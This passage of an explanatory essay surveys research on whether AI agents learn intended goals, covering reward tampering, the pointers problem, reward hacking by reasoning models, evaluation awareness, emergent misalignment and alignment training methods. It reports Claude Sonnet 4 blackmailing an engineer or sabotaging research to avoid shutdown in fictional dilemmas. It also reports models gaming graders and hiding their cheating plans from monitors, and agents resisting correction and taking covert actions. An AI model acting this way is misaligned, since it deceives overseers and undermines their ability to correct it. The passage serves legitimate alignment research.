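An agent that evaluates plans by its current program has no reason to inflate its future reward. But if it foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it has a reason to avoid the correction. An agent that tries to infer the intended reward welcomes correction if it considers the user trustworthy. However, it never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's actions relate to that reward. The designers have to specify the relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may ignore valid corrections. It may also use unacceptable means to get information, such as interrogating the user by force.

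An agent can also feed the reward program false information without changing the program. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy in which the reward depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are rather than on what the camera shows. An agent that has covered its lens knows that the diamonds are fake, so it gets no reward for them. But the reward program has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. One network might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A program written for the first network would reward the opposite behaviour in the second.

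### The pointers problem

John Wentworth describes a more general form of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on LessWrong. He argues that what people value is defined by variables in their own models of the world, and that many of these variables are latent, meaning that people infer them rather than observe them directly. For example, a doctor wants her patients to be free of pain, not just to say they feel fine. Pain is a latent variable in her model of the patient, and she estimates it from words, faces and movements.

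To give an agent the doctor's goal, designers have to connect the goal to whatever corresponds to pain in the agent's model. If that model describes nerve signals in great detail, it may have no single variable for pain, or it may have several that agree in ordinary patients but differ in patients under anaesthetic. A more accurate model doesn't solve this, because two accurate models can divide the same patient into different variables. If the designers instead reward what the doctor can observe, they reward reassuring words and faces.

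Friedl and colleagues set the pointers problem aside by assuming that the agent and its developers share the same variables and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. Their impossibility results therefore hold even if someone solves that problem.

The problem may be less severe than it looks. People with different models of the body can still talk to each other about pain, and a network trained on human writing may acquire concepts close to theirs. Wentworth has since studied whether different learners tend to form similar concepts. But even if a network contains a variable that matches the doctor's concept of pain, someone still has to make the agent pursue it.

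### Is reward what a trained agent wants?

The agents in the analyses of reward tampering maximize reward by definition. Everitt and colleagues use the term "RL agent" for anything that optimizes a reward signal, and they don't discuss whether training produces such an agent. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the premise that RL agents maximize reward. He argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and that an agent trained this way need not care about reward at all.

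His example is an agent that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the computations that were active at the time, such as those for recognizing and grasping rubbish. If the agent later works out that the button produces the reward, it could press the button itself. But this knowledge gives it no reason to do so, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, not to seek button presses.

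The same reasoning applies to the mouse and the plate. If no mouse in training set off the plate without taking the cheese, no update strengthened that behaviour. Turner's argument therefore weakens the inference that the mouse will pursue the plate because the plate is the nearest cause of the reward, but it also weakens the inference that the mouse will pursue the cheese because the cheese causes the reward. What the mouse comes to pursue depends on which computations were active when the reward arrived, and those may have concerned the corner.

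Turner's reply is strongest when tampering was never rewarded in training. If an agent sometimes tries to exploit its grader and succeeds, the reward strengthens whatever led to the attempt. By Turner's own account, training may then produce an agent that seeks ways to exploit graders. This is more likely if, before it first exploits a grader, the agent can already reason about how people will score its work.

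### Models that reason about their graders

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, describes such a case in a language model. While being trained on programming tasks, the model learned to make the tests pass without solving the problem, and it discussed these plans openly in the reasoning it wrote before answering. When the researchers penalized it for such reasoning, it learned to leave out its plans but kept cheating.

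*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports similar behaviour in models that companies had already released. The models altered the code that measured their performance or retrieved the answer that the grader would compare theirs with. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether such a strategy matched the user's intentions, the model consistently answered that it did not. o3 could identify the intended goal, but this was not enough to make it pursue that goal.

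These reports make it hard to argue that models exploit their graders only because they misunderstand the task, but they don't establish that the models want high scores. A model may have learned a few tricks that worked in training, and its written reasoning may describe a trick without showing what led the model to use it. A model may also attend to the tests as evidence of what the user wants, which is often reasonable.

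### How far behaviour in training predicts behaviour elsewhere

Watching more behaviour of the same kind may not settle which explanation is right. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in training. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results but not the model.

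In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level A and 60% at level B. At level A, treatment 1 helps everyone and treatment 0 helps half. At level B, each treatment helps a third. The AI must then treat patients who take a second drug that puts all of them at level A.

It might seem obvious that the AI will choose treatment 1, which helped everyone at that level. But patients who would otherwise be at level B may differ in other ways, and the data don't show how they would respond at level A. Treatment 1 helped 40% of all patients in training while they were at level A, and treatment 0 helped 20%. The AI may believe that either treatment would help all of the remaining 60% or none of them. The possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0, in the AI's model, therefore ranges between

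0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 and (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8

The range includes positive and negative numbers, so the observer can't rule out either choice. The range narrows if the new conditions were common in training. If 90% of patients had been at level A, with the same success rates there, treatment 1 would be better by at least 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, so the observer could predict that the AI would choose it.

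Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the agent in several environments can also narrow the range. This is another argument for variety, although here variety helps the observer predict the agent and may not help the agent learn the right goal. If the observer knows that the causes of some variable will change but not how, no amount of data from the original environment can rule out any decision.

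This all assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal. Suppose instead that the AI pursues its own notion of health, which includes at least 90% of the cases where a patient is healthy by the intended measure. The calculated range then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption about how the two notions are related, it widens to between −1 and 1, which excludes nothing. If the AI does choose treatment 0, the observer can't tell from that choice alone whether the AI has an unexpected belief or an unexpected goal.

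### What would show that a model pursues the grader's approval?

Researchers can separate a model's beliefs from its goals by changing what it believes about its grader while keeping the task and the user's wishes the same. Suppose a user wants fast code, a program measures the code's speed, and the model has learned in training to stop the program's clock. The table compares three possible explanations of the model's behaviour.

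| What the model finds out | If it pursues fast code | If it has only a habit of stopping the clock | If it pursues a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock is protected but the file with the scores is not | Writes fast code | Tries to stop the clock | Edits the file |
| The grader mistakenly rewards slow code | Writes fast code | Tries to stop the clock | Writes slow code |
| Nobody will grade the result | Writes fast code | Tries to stop the clock | Has no reason to do either |

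Editing the file once would be weak evidence, since the model might have learned that trick too. The evidence is strong if the model's behaviour keeps following its beliefs about the grader across many unfamiliar changes, including ones that make a high score useless to the user. The instructions must also make the user's wishes clear. Otherwise, the model might write slow code because it thinks the user wants it.

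The test fails if the model doesn't believe what the researchers tell it. For example, it may suspect that the message "nobody will grade this" is itself part of a test. Anthropic described a related problem in the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. The suspicion therefore had some effect on the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show whether the model was seeking approval or had learned to be more careful in situations that look like tests.

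Like the maze agent, a language model may have different goals in different settings. It might try to get high scores in programming tasks but try to do what the user wants in ordinary conversation. So researchers would have to vary its beliefs about the grader separately in each setting.

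## Do language models generalize better from reasons or from more varied examples?

In a maze, only the reward can show the mouse what its designers want. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a vast amount of text what coins and walls are, and why people want coins, before anyone rewards it. Designers can also tell it to "get the coin, wherever it is", which distinguishes the coin from the wall even if the two are together in every level, and they can explain why they want the coin. The model may still not pursue that goal. OpenAI's o3 cheated even though it could tell METR that its strategy went against the user's intentions.

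Language models train in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate sample answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that it produces itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models resist these later stages and revert to tendencies from pretraining. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely case at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes sabotaged a competitor's research or blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, but these dilemmas involved acting through software tools. It misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that where safety training offers no guidance, the model behaves like the AIs in the stories it learned from.

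Developers can fill such gaps with examples from more situations. They can also teach the principle behind the examples and hope the model applies it elsewhere.

### Variety and skill

Variety helps language models solve problems. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, selected two sets of equal size from one pool of correct worked solutions. One set contained many different routes to the answer, and the other contained similar routes. They fine-tuned a copy of the model OLMo3-7B on each set and then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. On kinds of puzzle missing from fine-tuning, the copy trained on diverse solutions led by 16.9 percentage points in coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. The reinforcement learning included those kinds of puzzle, so they weren't entirely new to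 either copy.

The likely explanation lies in how this form of reinforcement learning works. It compares several attempts at the same problem and learns nothing if all succeed or all fail. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how often they produce mixed results, meaning some right and some wrong answers to the same problem. With eight attempts per problem, a model that solves every problem half the time produces mixed results more than 99% of the time, while a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest produces none. Zhang and colleagues looked for this difference in two other copies of OLMo3-7B, one fine-tuned on diverse solutions and the other on similar solutions, both from a different collection. Before any reinforcement learning, the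 copy trained on diverse solutions produced mixed results on 54.7% of 64 mathematics problems, compared with 46.9% for the copy trained on similar solutions, although the first copy was slightly less accurate on average.

This is evidence about competence. The goal in every puzzle is a correct answer, so the tests would not reveal a wrong goal. Research on environments for training language-model agents has a related gap. Developers add scenarios to make agents generalize, but Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that ways of measuring the environments' diversity remain under-researched.

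### Good behaviour from one subject

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment that measured honesty and similar behaviour as well as skill. The researchers generated conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains, and gave each one criteria for grading the response. They replaced 5% of the ordinary data in one model's reinforcement learning with these conversations. This model beat one trained for the same amount on ordinary data alone on 44 of 53 independent evaluations. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points, with 30 significant improvements and 3 significant losses.

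Improvement did not require all twelve domains. Another model, whose 5% consisted only of health conversations, did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, it scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.136 for the ordinary model. Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that training strengthens traits that affect behaviour in many domains. If so, a language model may need fewer kinds of situation than the maze agents did, because pretraining has already connected honesty about medicine with honesty about code.

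### Training that selects the wrong policy

Success on one set of tasks can also go with failure on another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built small language models to demonstrate this:

1. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice questions. The questions themselves were the same under both labels.
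2. They wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under A and refuses under B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name.
3. They fine-tuned a model on equal numbers of both, after which it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.
4. They applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers.

The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under B. Training on B had the opposite effect. Since the questions were identical, the model had not lost the knowledge it needed.

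Barzdukas and colleagues treat such a model as a mixture of fixed policies with adjustable weights:

π(answer | question) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(answer | question), where wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ)

If rᵢ is policy i's average reward in training and R is the average for the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R). Policies with the best training reward eventually take all the weight, however they behave outside training. If two policies tie for the best reward r*, the gap between their η values changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R), so the lead of the one that starts with more weight grows as long as some worse policy remains. In this idealized model, reinforcement learning amplifies an initial preference for a proxy goal even when the intended goal earns the same reward.

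Training on more tasks doesn't necessarily help. In a version with six labels, training on three made the model refuse under the other three. In another version, where the labels were years, training on tasks from 2025 left the model underperforming on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its results for 2027. The models behaved this way because the researchers had first taught them the policies to choose from, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how often they arise naturally.

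A model's ability to tell tests from real use may be the natural counterpart of the labels. This complicates the proposal to broaden alignment training until it covers the decisions that matter most, such as whether to evade human control. Training on those decisions in many settings gives direct feedback where developers would otherwise have to rely on extrapolation. But opportunities to evade control are rare in ordinary use, and a model may recognize the training examples as artificial. Behaving well only when a situation looks like a test would then earn as much reward as behaving well everywhere. It is also unclear what to vary, since conversations have no obvious coordinates as mazes do.

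Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 give some support to this worry. Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, in situations far from this training. Sonnet 4.5 also often wrote that it was probably in a test, though this doesn't show that training on the dilemmas caused it to do so.

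### What narrow examples teach, and what added examples hide

Bad behaviour can also spread from one subject to others. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment.

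In a control experiment, the assistant's answers were the same, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. The resulting models seemed normal, so the code's effect depended on the apparent reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the request removes the need to assume malicious intentions.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the further a prompt was from the training prompts, the less the harmful fine-tuning affected the model's response to it. The paper measured distance by comparing the activity that prompts produced inside the network before the fine-tuning. This distance correlated strongly with the size of the effect in all twelve settings tested.

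In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding good examples would fix the problem. The models passed the usual tests. The researchers then changed the test questions to resemble the harmful training data, for instance by asking for the answer as Python code. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Training | Usual questions | Questions with a cue from training |
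|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful conversations | 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The helpful conversations reduced the misbehaviour, and almost removed it in the third row, but they mostly taught the models where not to misbehave. A simpler experiment shows why. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes of which 20% were for fish, and every fish recipe contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip. The rule "be harmful when fish are involved" fits these recipes as well as any rule could. Harmless recipes without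 fish are consistent with that rule, so they add variety to the training without adding a distinguishing situation.

The last row of the table shows that a stated reason can itself become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues found a more extreme case with inoculation prompting, a method that adds an instruction to harmful training examples to make the behaviour seem appropriate. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers matching Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, most of these models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When tested with it, the inoculated models nearly always did. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. If the models had learned the instruction as the reason for the behaviour,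 they should not have responded to its opposite in the same way. But the effect varied widely between training runs, and a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour in models trained with a differently worded instruction.

### Examples that come with reasons

Developers have also trained models on principles directly. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, a model first answers requests with written safety rules in its prompt and reasons about which ones apply. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules on its own. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

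In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI stress-tested this method as a way to prevent covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often included references to possibly being in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so the figures may overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

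Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without reasons more directly. They fine-tuned copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy misbehaved in dilemmas involving blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Sizes are in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Added training data | Size | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
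| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well and reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

To get the reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the sample answers, for example to weigh its uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The model's private reasoning was switched off, and the answers explain the choice to the reader.

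The advice data provide the more interesting test because in training a person had the dilemma and the model only talked about it, while in the evaluation the model itself had something to gain and could act. In a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, the copy trained on advice also did better than those trained on dilemmas. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers left out the last step in producing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles.

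The reasons may not explain all of this, because the better answers differed in other ways too. The extra instructions also called for transparency and deference to people, and rewriting can improve an answer's substance along with its explanation. The amount of data doesn't explain the results, which were similar when each data set had exactly 8,000 conversations.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. Training on a large, well-constructed set reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of documents about the principles persisted through reinforcement learning.

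Variety also helped. Most of the safety training environments contained a harmful request and little else. The researchers added descriptions of software tools and more complicated background instructions to some, without changing the requests. No task required the tools, but scores on the dilemmas improved faster. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of reasons and variety add to each other. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Anthropic has since found other failures in simulated work settings, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

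### When the examples contradict the reasons

Results from other groups are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, studies midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. One copy of a model was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, including why they rejected the alternative. A second copy was trained on as many documents about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither set. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code. On questions similar to the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst, as expected. On realistic agent tasks, their average scores were about the same. Unlike Anthropic's work, this study included no safety training after the documents, which may explain part of the difference in results.

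In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a test much like the coin and the wall. A model assigns trading crews to voyages in an invented world. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that divides the work by fixed rules, without mentioning cost. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit lead to the same choice.

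When the motives conflicted in the test, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The examples fitted both motives, so the difference came from the documents. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues' short explanations determined which feature their agent learned to follow when colour, shape and texture all fitted the reward.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured profit. After that, the copy trained on the charter followed it only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still recalled the charter and stated a preference for it over profit about as often as before. In CoinRun, placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of levels taught agents the intended goal much more reliably, whereas in this experiment the same share of contrary examples overrode a motive that millions of words had described.

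This isn't necessarily a failure of understanding, because the 164 examples were the only unambiguous evidence of how to do the job. A new clerk who saw them might also conclude that profit comes first. But developers' examples and rewards contain mistakes, and these results suggest that a few consistent mistakes can outweigh the stated principles.

In another experiment, the documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the examples covered only five. Training on the documents raised the share of correct choices on the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses in general terms without showing anyone apply them. In an invented programming language, models followed the rules missing from the examples less often after fine-tuning than before. Baines and colleagues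 ran most conditions only once, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones in their study.

### Understanding or a richer pattern?

A model trained on reasons may have learned what makes an action right and look for that in each new case. Or it may have learned that certain situations call for careful, principled prose, and that such prose ends in a harmless choice. Either way, it would do better than a model trained on actions alone. The model's own explanation can't establish which it learned. *Self-CTRL* (2026) observes that models' explanations are often unfaithful to their decisions and that models often don't follow the principles they state. Some of Baines and colleagues' models quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew.

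The existing evidence is mixed. The trained behavior carried over from giving advice to acting under threat of shutdown, which would be unlikely if the model had learned only a simple pattern. But a model that grasped the charter's purpose should have coped better with the two missing clauses, and an instruction should not have triggered the behavior it forbade.

An experiment could separate the effect of reasons from that of varied examples by keeping the examples fixed and changing only the reason. One of the charter's rules favours the crew with the fewest voyages that year. One copy of a model would learn from documents that the rule exists because crews need the income, and a second that it exists because they need the practice. A third would learn the rule without a reason. All three would then train on the same examples, in which the crew with the fewest voyages is always both the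 poorest and the least practised. In the test, these facts would differ, and each copy would be told to choose whatever serves the rule's purpose.

| Crew with the fewest voyages | Rule only | Reason is income | Reason is practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich but out of practice | Chooses it | Chooses another crew | Chooses it |
| Poor but well practised elsewhere | Chooses it | Chooses it | Chooses another crew |
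| Poor and out of practice, in unfamiliar wording | Chooses it | Chooses it | Chooses it |

If the copies diverge as predicted in the table, the reason has affected what they do and not just how they write. The third row tests whether they respond to the facts rather than to phrases from the documents. The researchers could also change the models' beliefs without changing the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses documents to give models opposing beliefs to measure whether they seek reward. Similar documents could teach one copy that crews in a certain port are rich and another that they are poor.

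A model might pass the test with ships and fail it with hospitals, so the test would have to cover many subjects and many changes of fact. The more of these a model handled correctly, the less it would matter whether we called its ability understanding or a very rich pattern. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that an agent that copes with every relevant change has the information that a causal model would contain, whatever form that information takes.

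A model that passed might still understand the purpose but pursue it only weakly. Baines and colleagues tested this by raising the price of the crew that the charter favoured. After training on ambiguous examples, the model kept choosing that crew as the price rose, but after training with 2% contrary examples, it chose that crew less and less often.
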